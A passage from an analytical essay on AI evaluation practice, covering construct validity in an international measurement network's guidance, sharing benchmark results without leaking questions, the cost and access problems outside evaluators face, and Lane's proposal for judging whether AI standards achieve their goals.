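The network takes fewer ideas from social science, but they include the most important one, construct validity. Its February point about validity mentioned statistical validity and how well results carry over to the real world, but not construct validity. The July document lists steps for addressing it. Evaluators should explain how their tasks and metrics follow from their definition, compare the benchmark with others that target something similar, and discuss its weaknesses. They should also consider whether they want to predict a real-world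 outcome or measure an abstract concept, a distinction that Salaudeen and colleagues make. The bibliography includes their paper and those by Wallach, Chouldechova and Bean and their respective colleagues.

The document asks for evidence of construct validity, but mostly as written reasons. An evaluator could follow all of this advice without calculating any correlation between the benchmark and another measure. Some of the evidence that the *Standards* call for, such as relations to other variables, usually needs new data. NIST lists how evaluators can judge a benchmark's validity from public information as an unsolved question, and the network expects outside evaluators to do much the same thing.

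Two other features weaken the advice. The network leaves the interpretation of results out of the document's scope, whereas the *Standards* treat validity as a matter of how people interpret scores. The network also uses "construct" inconsistently. The glossary defines it as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, but the main example is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, which by Salaudeen and colleagues' account is close to something evaluators can test directly.

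Even the basic terms are unsettled. The network's "capability elicitation" is called "performance optimization" in NIST's draft. The network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which others call a benchmark. Experts can also disagree about whether a paper contains a definition, as Bean and colleagues' reviewers did.

Construct validity is less prominent in guidance tied to legal duties. Developers of large AI models can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the network's document, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Someone who read that list carelessly might accept a precise, repeatable test that measures the wrong quality.

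### Sharing data without leaking the questions

Most developers publish an average score for each benchmark. If they also published which questions each model got right, outsiders could compare two models question by question, which makes the gap between them less uncertain, and could use item response theory to estimate how difficult each question is. Messing could reanalyze Terminal-Bench because the individual attempts were available.

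The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on evaluation practice, is building a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them, because teams currently record results in ways that are hard to combine. The July document would also help, since evaluators who keep complete records can share them.

Publishing the questions themselves is riskier because they can end up in training data, so NIST withholds them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the agency began testing models in July on hidden datasets from outside experts, starting with image-based questions about quantum science, genomics and public safety. Experts who contribute a dataset learn how leading models do on it, and developers learn how their model compares with others. The program revives the neutral referee role from the Common Task Framework, which speech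 recognition researchers used in the 1980s.

Not everyone can check hidden questions, though. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and tests. A referee could publish which numbered questions each model got right without releasing their text. Analysts could then estimate difficulty and compare models, but they would have to trust the referee or an auditor with access to check that the answer key was correct and that the questions covered the right subjects.

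The centre's first benchmark with a private partner raises that problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, the partner, tested about 30 models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The company's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a model could give a novice. Question-and-answer scores don't measure that, but they may be a good way to choose which models to test with people.

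### Money, access and trained people

Testing has become expensive. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project ran a broad set of benchmarks on 30 models. Weidinger and colleagues report that it spent $38,000 on access to commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised processors to test the open ones. The $38,000 would have been higher if Anthropic and Microsoft had not let the project use their models for free.

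Outside evaluators depend on the companies they test, including for free access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has tried to set common terms for that relationship in an open letter. The terms are not binding, and Brookings has argued that access alone does not produce evidence. Evaluators who compete for the same invitations may also struggle to refuse bad terms unless most of them refuse together.

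Governments, like companies, can have conflicts of interest. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other governments presumably have their own aims. These aims needn't distort a recommendation about uncertainty intervals, but they could affect which risks the members choose to measure.

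There is no established route into the profession yet. Teachers can work from Hardt's book on benchmarks and Stanford's *AI Measurement Science*, and NIST (2026) lists among its tasks holding meetings at least twice a year where people can share what they have learned about building evaluations. Many people who can write a test harness have never studied validity, and few psychometricians have run a language model. Documents like the network's can help the first group learn about validity, but a checklist is a poor substitute for practice in judging whether a definition is good.

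### Do the standards themselves work?

Even if every evaluator adopted the July document, it would be unclear whether evaluations had become more accurate or decisions had improved. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, finds no shared method for judging whether AI standards achieve their goals, and little research on whether standards of any kind do. Standards bodies often treat publication as the goal. Lane proposes judging a standard the way economists judge a job-training scheme or a health programme.

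The first step is a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to lead to the goal. For the network's document, the inputs are staff time and money, the activities are workshops, and the output is the document itself. The intended outcome is better-run evaluations, and the goal is justified trust in AI. Counting downloads or citations would measure only the early part of this chain.

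The next step is to estimate what would have happened without the standard, for example by comparing the gains of evaluators who adopt it with the gains of those who don't. This comparison could overstate the standard's effect, because adoption is voluntary and the evaluators who choose it may already have been improving faster.

Lane points out that the outcomes also need valid measures. "Trust" is as much a construct as "reasoning", and a count of errors that suits hiring software may not suit farm machinery. A product may follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to attribute an outcome to any one of them. A standard that works in one industry may also fail in another. Standards can also do harm, for example when governments use them to keep foreign products out.

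Nobody has yet applied the approach to a standard for AI or anything else, and a full study could be expensive, although Lane notes that using existing data can keep the cost down. An institute could run a small trial of the network's document by giving 20 evaluation teams the same model and question about it, and giving the document to ten of them chosen at random. If the document works, those ten should reach more similar answers than the other ten, and better match how the model later performs in use.
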